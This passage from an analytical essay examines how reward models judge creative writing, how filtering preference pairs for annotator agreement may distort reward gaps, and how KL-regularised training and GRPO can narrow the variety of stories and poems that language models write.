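AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B also have the same English average and the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, and they differ by one point in the eighth, functional documents. Two different models would almost never match this closely by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Without either row, the scalar average rises to 54.7%. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so poor judgment of fiction would not be surprising even if its row is correct. RM-Mistral-7B must be better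 than chance in English, although Ying and colleagues describe the scalar models as statistically no better than chance. A model guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score within about 3 points of 50%.

The genre results are even less reliable, because the percentages imply only about 25 English poetry pairs and 11 Chinese ones. AceMath probably got 2 of the 11 Chinese pairs right, a score of 18.2% that the paper presents as a catastrophic failure.

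The pairs may be only loosely matched for length. Among the English pairs, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for winning responses and 593 for losing ones. These figures would be similar if the responses in each pair were close in length.

Ying and colleagues also filtered the benchmark itself for agreement, keeping a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response and the scores differed by at least 1 point. Scalar models therefore did badly even on pairs where most annotators agreed on the better response, which makes the result more worrying. But the benchmark can't show how they handle pairs that divide readers evenly. The English labels also come from only four annotators, so a model could lose points for not matching the tastes of a very small group.

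Other tests of creative judgment remove disputes more strictly. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged each of 350 creative-writing samples, and the team kept only the 207 on which all three agreed, removing 41% of the creative data.

*Artificial Hivemind* offers some evidence of how reward models perform on disputed responses. Across its full set of responses to open-ended requests, reward model scores correlated at 0.330 with people's average ratings. In four subsets of the most disputed responses, the correlation ranged from 0.337 down to −0.012. Part of this drop may be statistical, because when people disagree strongly about a response, its average rating tends to fall near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for any model to predict.

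### What happens when the data contain stories

If reward models judge fiction poorly because they have seen little of it, training on stories should help. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the winner.

The study's best reward model, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, chose the winning story 78% of the time. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time, and small open models without special training were right 56–60% of the time. So a scalar reward model can learn a preference about stories, as the much larger CreativePreferences study also found using votes on the same forum.

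Fein and colleagues also trained a simple model on interpretable features to find out what the winning stories had in common, and it predicted 61.2% of the choices. Stories did better when they described the protagonist's inner thoughts, broke the fourth wall or had witty, ironic dialogue. They did worse with long passages of world-building or a sustained first-person focus on the narrator. In one winning story, written to a 50-word limit, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then starts to shampoo her hair. These preferences are recognisably about writing, but they come from a single forum.

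The trained model's results elsewhere support this second point. It scored between 47% and 54% on four other writing tests and 67% on a fifth. Those tests mostly involve edited drafts and machine-written text, which are quite different from Reddit stories. In another check, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to select the best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the story selected as best 56.4% of the time. That is better than chance but modest for a choice between the supposed best and worst of 64.

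LitBench is a filtered dataset. Fein and colleagues removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. They also required the winner to be the later post, since earlier posts have more time to collect votes, and balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often. When they trained small reward models on two larger sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, built with fewer of these rules, accuracy levelled off lower, at 65% without the rule on posting times and 70% without the balancing for length.

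This is good evidence that selection can help a reward model learn about fiction, though the rules with measured benefits target misleading cues rather than disagreement. The test set follows the same rules, so a model that had learned to prefer longer stories would score worse on it. The 25% rule is the closest to an agreement filter, but it is weak for stories with few votes. It would keep a pair with 14 and 10 upvotes, even though 24 readers choosing between the stories by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

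*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement from training on stories. In its test, a model must pick the best of four stories, so guessing would give 25%. Two Skywork scalar models scored 31.0% and 32.7%, and the best off-the-shelf judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. After training on about 100,000 story pairs, a model based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%.

Only about 6,000 of those pairs compare two human-written stories, with readership deciding the winner. About 30,000 pair a human-written story with a version that a language model deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending. The reward model may therefore have partly learned to recognise human writing or a spoiled plot, rather than to choose between two good stories.

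Xia and colleagues, by contrast, kept disputed stories in their test set. Four language models ranked the stories for each prompt, and where the rankings clearly conflicted, people ranked the stories instead.

### Why these results don't isolate filtering

WritingPreferenceBench shows that several existing reward models judge creative writing poorly, and LitBench shows that training on stories can produce a better judge. Neither compares a reward model trained on filtered pairs with one trained on the same pairs before filtering, so their results have several possible explanations.

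One possible explanation is that the models in WritingPreferenceBench had seen too little creative writing. A developer who collects mostly factual questions and code will have few story pairs with or without a filter. LitBench fits this explanation well, because its gain came from adding tens of thousands of story pairs. It doesn't show that a filter had removed such pairs from other developers' data.

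Accuracy also depends on the base model. When Xia and colleagues trained on the same story pairs but started from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 61.4% instead of 75.0%. Written reasoning doesn't always help. The best reward model in WritingPreferenceBench writes out its reasoning, but in LitBench, adding reasoning to a generative reward model lowered its accuracy to 72%. General-purpose language models averaged 53.9% on WritingPreferenceBench, little better than the scalar reward models, so the weakness isn't specific to one way of training a reward model.

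Finally, the labels measure different things. An upvote can reflect a joke, a well-known author or a good posting time, and voters may not have read both stories. WritingPreferenceBench uses scores from a few trained annotators. If one model predicts Reddit votes with 78% accuracy and another predicts those annotators' preferences with 53% accuracy, the gap may be mostly because the first task is easier, or because the first model was trained on labels like those in its test.

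### An experiment that would isolate it

A controlled experiment would change only the filter. Researchers could collect 10,000 pairs, half of them creative, and have three annotators from a single pool vote on each pair. Suppose all three agree on 2,000 of the creative pairs and 2,500 of the others. The researchers could then train five copies of the same starting model, each on a different version of the data.

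| Training set | Creative pairs | Other pairs | Selection and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 2,000 | 2,500 | Unanimous pairs only |
| Matched | 2,000 | 2,500 | Random pairs, majority labels |
| Balanced | 2,250 | 2,250 | Random pairs, majority labels |
| Full | 5,000 | 5,000 | All pairs, majority labels |
| Soft-label | 2,000 | 2,500 | The matched pairs, labelled with vote shares |

Comparing the filtered set with the matched set would show the effect of removing disputed pairs with the amount and mix of data held constant. The matched and balanced sets differ only in their share of creative pairs, and the balanced and full sets differ only in size. The soft-label set would show whether any problem with the matched set comes from the disputed pairs or from treating a 2–1 vote as a certain win. The filtered model should beat the matched one on new stories and poems if filtering improves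 creative judgment, but do worse, at least on qualities such as originality and voice, if filtering removes information about taste.

The test pairs must not go through the same filter as the training pairs. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judges of serial drama, shows one way to keep disputed pairs. Five people judged each pair, and in one batch of 135 pairs, 114 had at least four votes for the same version. The other 21 stayed in the dataset as a separate disagreement set. For the filtering experiment, ten votes on each of 2,000 creative test pairs would show reasonably well which pairs divide readers. Asking some readers to judge the same pairs again would help separate near-ties from firm differences in taste.

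Accuracy alone could miss the main effect, because filtering can make a reward model overestimate the size of a majority without changing which response it prefers. The researchers should also compare the model's predicted vote shares with the real ones. Expert ratings of coherence, originality and voice, used as Gooding and Mansoor used SummEval, would show which qualities each reward model learned to reward.

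A test set of 2,000 pairs would be large enough to detect moderate effects. If two reward models choose differently on 20% of the pairs, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 2 points. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run several times with different random samples, because Gooding and Mansoor got such different results from their mixed and random sets, even though the sets were similar. Running the experiment with both a scalar and a generative reward model would show whether the effect depends on the model's design.

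The experiment should also include a filter that uses a model instead of votes. Liu and colleagues had people check the pairs that such filters kept. People agreed with 69% of the labels kept by an older model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and 86% of those kept by the two reward models in the final Skywork pipeline. A better filtering model helps on general data, but creative pairs may be harder. In WritingPreferenceBench, the predictions of Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B matched only 53.1% of the English labels, so a filter that kept only matching labels would discard about 47% of those pairs.

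Researchers could try a cheaper version with simulated readers first. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) offers a precedent by varying the quality and number of annotations separately. Its simulated annotators choose the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true difference in reward and β sets how reliable they are. With 40,000 annotations, raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. A separate test held β at 1 and varied the number of annotations from 5,000 to 40,000.

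That simulation treats all disagreement as error around one true reward. To study taste, researchers could add two groups of simulated readers who agree about polish but want opposite styles, then vary the size of the minority. If the groups are the same size, the filter should make little difference to a scalar reward model, because their votes on style cancel out either way. With a 65–35 split, the filter should make the majority's style look much more widely preferred than it is. Researchers could measure this distortion in the simulation before paying for the 50,000 human votes that the full experiment needs.

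## Does the effect reach what language models write?

Chatbot users see only what the policy writes, so a distorted reward gap affects them only if training passes the distortion on to the policy. Training can also exaggerate a gap that the reward model has learned accurately, which limits what better handling of disputed pairs can achieve.

### From a reward gap to a share of poems

Policy training maximises reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the original model ρ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the policy that does this best:

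π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probability of response A by that of response B removes Z and leaves the odds:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [ρ(A|x) / ρ(B|x)] × e^(d/β).

Suppose 65% of readers prefer a plain poem to an ornate one, and the original model is equally likely to write either. A reward model trained on soft labels learns a reward gap of 0.62 between them. If β is 1, the odds are 1.86 to 1 in favor of the plain poem, and the policy writes it 65% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are 488 to 1, and the policy writes it 99.8% of the time. The reward model represents the minority's preference correctly in both cases, but when β is 0.1 the policy almost never writes the ornate poem they prefer.

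*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls a policy "preference matching" if its outputs match the preferences the reward model predicts. It recommends this only for prompts with no single correct answer, and notes that without a penalty, the policy would write only what the majority prefers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

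The next table shows how often the policy would choose the ornate poem under three ways of using three votes per pair.

| Use of three votes | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 35% | 22% | 1 in 489 |
| Majority vote | 28% | 13% | 1 in 11,600 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 14% | 2% | 1 in 116 million |

The filter does the most practical harm when the penalty is fairly strong, because with a weak penalty the ornate poem almost disappears whichever method the developer uses.

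The unanimity filter triples the best-fitting reward gap for every pair, because it changes the odds from p/(1 − p) to p³/(1 − p)³. This has the same effect on the policy as cutting β to a third, so a developer could cancel it by tripling β. This holds only if the reward model fits the surviving votes exactly, so it doesn't cover preferences that the model fails to learn because the filter removed too many examples of them.

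These figures describe the end point of training, but developers usually stop earlier, and a policy can't adjust each poem's probability independently. The result also depends on the starting model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) notes that when two responses earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the original model writes nine plain poems for every ornate one, equal rewards keep the ratio at nine to one for any β.

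### When training divides rewards by their spread

The calculation so far assumes that the size of the reward gap reaches the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, removes much of that information. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, credit it to Shao and colleagues (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the method converts each reward r into an "advantage":

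advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a group has two plain poems, each with a reward of 0.62, and two ornate ones, each with a reward of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.31, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the gap were 6.2. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the gap.

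The penalty doesn't restore the lost information. Take two poems that the original model is equally likely to write, and let p be the policy's probability of choosing the one with the higher reward. In Vojnovic and Yun's large-group limit, the normalised reward and GRPO's penalty balance when

√(p(1 − p)) = β(p − ½), which gives p = ½ + 1 / (2√(1 + β²)).

The reward gap d has dropped out. The table compares the resulting share of plain poems with the share under ordinary rewards.

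| Readers who prefer plain | Ordinary, β = 1 | Normalised, β = 1 | Ordinary, β = 0.1 | Normalised, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 85% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 65% | 65% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Under normalisation, a poem that 55% of readers prefer does as well as one that 90% prefer, so soft labels can't protect the minority by keeping the score gap small. A filter that triples every score gap also does no extra harm by widening them, because the division cancels the factor of three. It could still do harm by changing which poem scores higher or which features the reward model responds to.

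Real groups contain more than two kinds of response, which weakens the effect. If one of the four poems is a failure with a reward of −5, two plain poems score 0.62 and an ornate one scores 0, the plain poems each have an advantage of 0.66 and the ornate one has 0.40, a difference of 0.26 instead of 2. A small difference in taste therefore has little influence while the policy still produces obvious failures, but it can dominate training once those failures stop.

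Liu, Chen and colleagues identified a related problem in mathematics, where GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. If success means writing the plain poem, GRPO gives a prompt extra weight when the policy has almost stopped writing ornate poems for it.

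Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the existing method RLOO is equivalent to it up to a constant factor. According to Vojnovic and Yun, dropping the division makes the reward part of the objective match ordinary RLHF again. But Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to 0, which is reasonable when a program can check the answers. With a learned preference about poems, a β of 0 would eventually give all the probability to the majority's favourite, however small its lead. Protecting the minority's preference requires both an unnormalised reward and a fairly strong penalty.

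GRPO is best known for reasoning tasks, but developers can also use it with learned preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a response's reward is its average score against the rest of the group under a learned preference model. This version keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### A preference for familiar text

Models might write alike even if developers kept every pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar text, so preference data favour conventional responses even before filtering.

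They tested this on the original HelpSteer dataset. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured familiarity by how probable a base model found each response. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives conventional wording a high probability. They then fitted

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log ρ(y|x) + noise,

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the extra reward for being typical. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. Annotators did rate more typical responses as more helpful when correctness was equal. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so a filter based on disagreement between annotators can't have caused this.

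Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(1 + α/β) e^(r_true(x, y)/β).

If two poems are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. An exponent of 2, for example, would turn odds of three to one in the original model into nine to one. The preference for familiar text therefore breaks ties in quality, which are common in creative work.

The size of this effect on poems is uncertain. The formula uses the probability of a whole response, but the test used the probability per token (a word or part of a word), so the estimate of 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent. Applied per token, it would give a poem whose tokens are 10% more probable on average an advantage of about 0.05 in reward. With β at 0.1 and rewards on the same scale, that would multiply its odds by 1.7, far less than the factor of 488 from a 65% vote. The test also matched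 responses for correctness but not for clarity. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects quality.

Keeping disputed pairs could strengthen or weaken the preference for familiar text. Suppose 55% of readers choose the more familiar of two equally good poems, and a dataset has 1,000 such pairs. With one vote each, about 550 labels favour the familiar poem and 450 the other. A filter that requires three unanimous votes keeps about 166 pairs favouring the familiar poem and 91 favouring the other. Filtering therefore raises the familiar poem's share from 55% to 65%, but leaves the reward model only about a quarter of the pairs to learn from. No experiment seems to have compared these two effects.

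### Which stage of training narrows the range

Developers usually train a base model on example responses before they use any preference pairs. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no votes and so has no disputed pairs to filter. If most of the loss of variety happens during this stage, a filter on preference pairs can't be the main cause.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the published stages of the Tulu 3 model to measure how much several continuations of the same poem differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made similar measurements on two versions of Olmo 3, a model with public training data: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct,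 which answers directly. The table gives each change as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | −54% | −22% | |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest loss of variety in every row. DPO adds a noticeable loss in two rows, and it roughly halved the variety remaining in Tulu 3's poems. A filter could be responsible for part of the loss from DPO, but these comparisons don't vary how developers chose the preference pairs.

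Karouzos and colleagues think the composition of the training data explains the difference between the Olmo versions. Think was trained on the outputs of two teacher models, and Instruct on a wider mix. Instruct's supervised stage started from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, also found that supervised fine-tuning need not narrow a model. Before this fine-tuning, three of their four models repeated answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. With enough human answers to train on, all four came close to the human rate. The same might work with stories, though the researchers tested only surveys and computer code.

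The training stages are not fully independent, because teacher models may have had preference training of their own. If a filter shaped a teacher's taste, the student could pick up that taste from the teacher's example stories, and the loss would appear in the student's supervised fine-tuning stage. Comparing the stages of one model would not reveal the filter's role.

Some uniformity in what models write has nothing to do with literary taste. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts calling for an even spread of choices, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and links this to training models to follow instructions. A model that can't vary its answer when every option is equally good may also have trouble varying its characters' names.

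### Elias and the lighthouse

Language models' default stories have become narrow in their names and settings, which are easier to count than style. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five versions of the request "write a story". At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

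The researchers then searched Olmo 3's training data. The eleven words were rare in the base model's training text. Of the 78,958 stories used in later training, only 3,053 contained any of them. The share of stories with at least one of the words was 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% among the preferred responses in DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

The rising share suggests, but doesn't show, that preference labels taught the model to write about lighthouses. For the preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred responses. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the labels wouldn't have trained the model to favour them. Counting the rejected stories too would be a simple check, and training the model again without the 3,053 stories would be a stronger test. Hamilton and Mimno speculate about another cause, that training teaches models to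 avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories. Writing about an invented lighthouse keeper is a safe way to avoid both.

Removing the familiar names might not restore variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested several remedies on 20 models and 44,782 stories. When the most common names were banned, the models converged on new ones. A method that kept a running count of names and favoured less-used ones worked much better, cutting the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The narrowing therefore seems to be more general than a tendency to repeat a few words in a few documents. But the remedy changed only names, so the stories could still have the same plot.

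### Training on five versions of the same ratings

The toxicity experiment by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, provides evidence that the way disagreement is handled changes a policy. In the experiment, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. Their ratings covered 1,761 responses, with an average of 3.1 raters per response. The researchers prepared five versions of the toxicity ratings, then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each version.

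Requiring full consensus reduced toxicity least, perhaps because it left so few examples. Raters differed on about 85% of responses, so the rule probably kept about 260 of the 1,761. It was also stricter than most agreement filters, because it counted a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale as disagreement.

The advantage of averaging over majority voting is more informative. Both methods give each response one label, so the two datasets should be similar in size unless many responses had no majority. That advantage therefore suggests that how developers combine votes can affect a policy even when they discard little data.

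The identity of the raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. So differences between groups of annotators affect what the trained model writes, at least on these measures.

None of the outcomes involved creative writing. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for toxicity and emotional awareness, and its scores agreed with experts' 85% of the time. The researchers set each model to always output its most likely next word, so it gave one fixed response per prompt. This makes the scores repeatable, but they can't show whether any treatment changed how varied a model's writing was. A version for fiction would need many stories per prompt, and readers with known and different tastes to judge them.

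In a separate test, the team compared DPO with GRPO on combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the effect of normalising rewards.

### The default style and the readers it leaves out

When a policy has no information about the reader, a uniform default can satisfy the most users per request. If 65% of readers prefer plain verse and the rest prefer another style, a policy that always writes plain verse satisfies 65% of them. A policy that mixes the two styles 65–35 satisfies only 54.5% (0.65² + 0.35²), because it more often gives readers the style they don't prefer. A uniform default also lets users know what to expect and ask for something different.

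Karouzos and colleagues' results on creative writing partly support this defence. On story prompts, both final Olmo models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, but GPT-4.1-mini chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept almost all the diversity but won only about half their comparisons. But a base model is easy to beat, and comparing stories in pairs doesn't penalise a model for repeating itself across stories, which readers may tire of.

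Policies with the same average can also differ in which readers they disappoint. With the uniform policy, it is the same 35% every time. A reader who asks for five poems has an 88% chance of getting at least one in ornate verse if the policy writes it 35% of the time, but a 1% chance if the policy writes it 0.2% of the time. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a similar conflict across users, in which each person benefits from the model's help while the overall range of writing shrinks.

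Readers who know they want ornate verse can ask for it. This should work if the reward model has learned from enough such requests, since the reward depends on the prompt as well as the poem. Asking helps less when readers would recognise a poem they like but couldn't describe it in advance.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, shows those readers more of the range by asking the model for several responses along with the probability of each. On poems, it raised the average diversity score from 11.4% to 21.9%, with comparable quality as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People rated the variety of the poems 2.39 on a four-point scale, up from 1.90. On Tulu 3 after DPO, the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, so much of the variety had survived training and was missing only from the default response. But users have to know the technique, and most people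 who ask for a poem will see only the default.

Developers could instead change what they reward. The method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by how often the policy already produces that kind of outcome, so common outcomes earn less. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues raise the reward for good responses that the original model rarely writes, by enough that the best policy would produce every good response equally often.

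This second approach depends on which responses count as good, so the size of the reward gap matters again. Suppose a developer accepts any poem that scores within 1 point of the best. With soft labels, the ornate poem is 0.62 points behind and qualifies. With a reward model trained only on unanimous pairs, it is 1.86 points behind and counts as a failure, even though 35% of readers prefer it.
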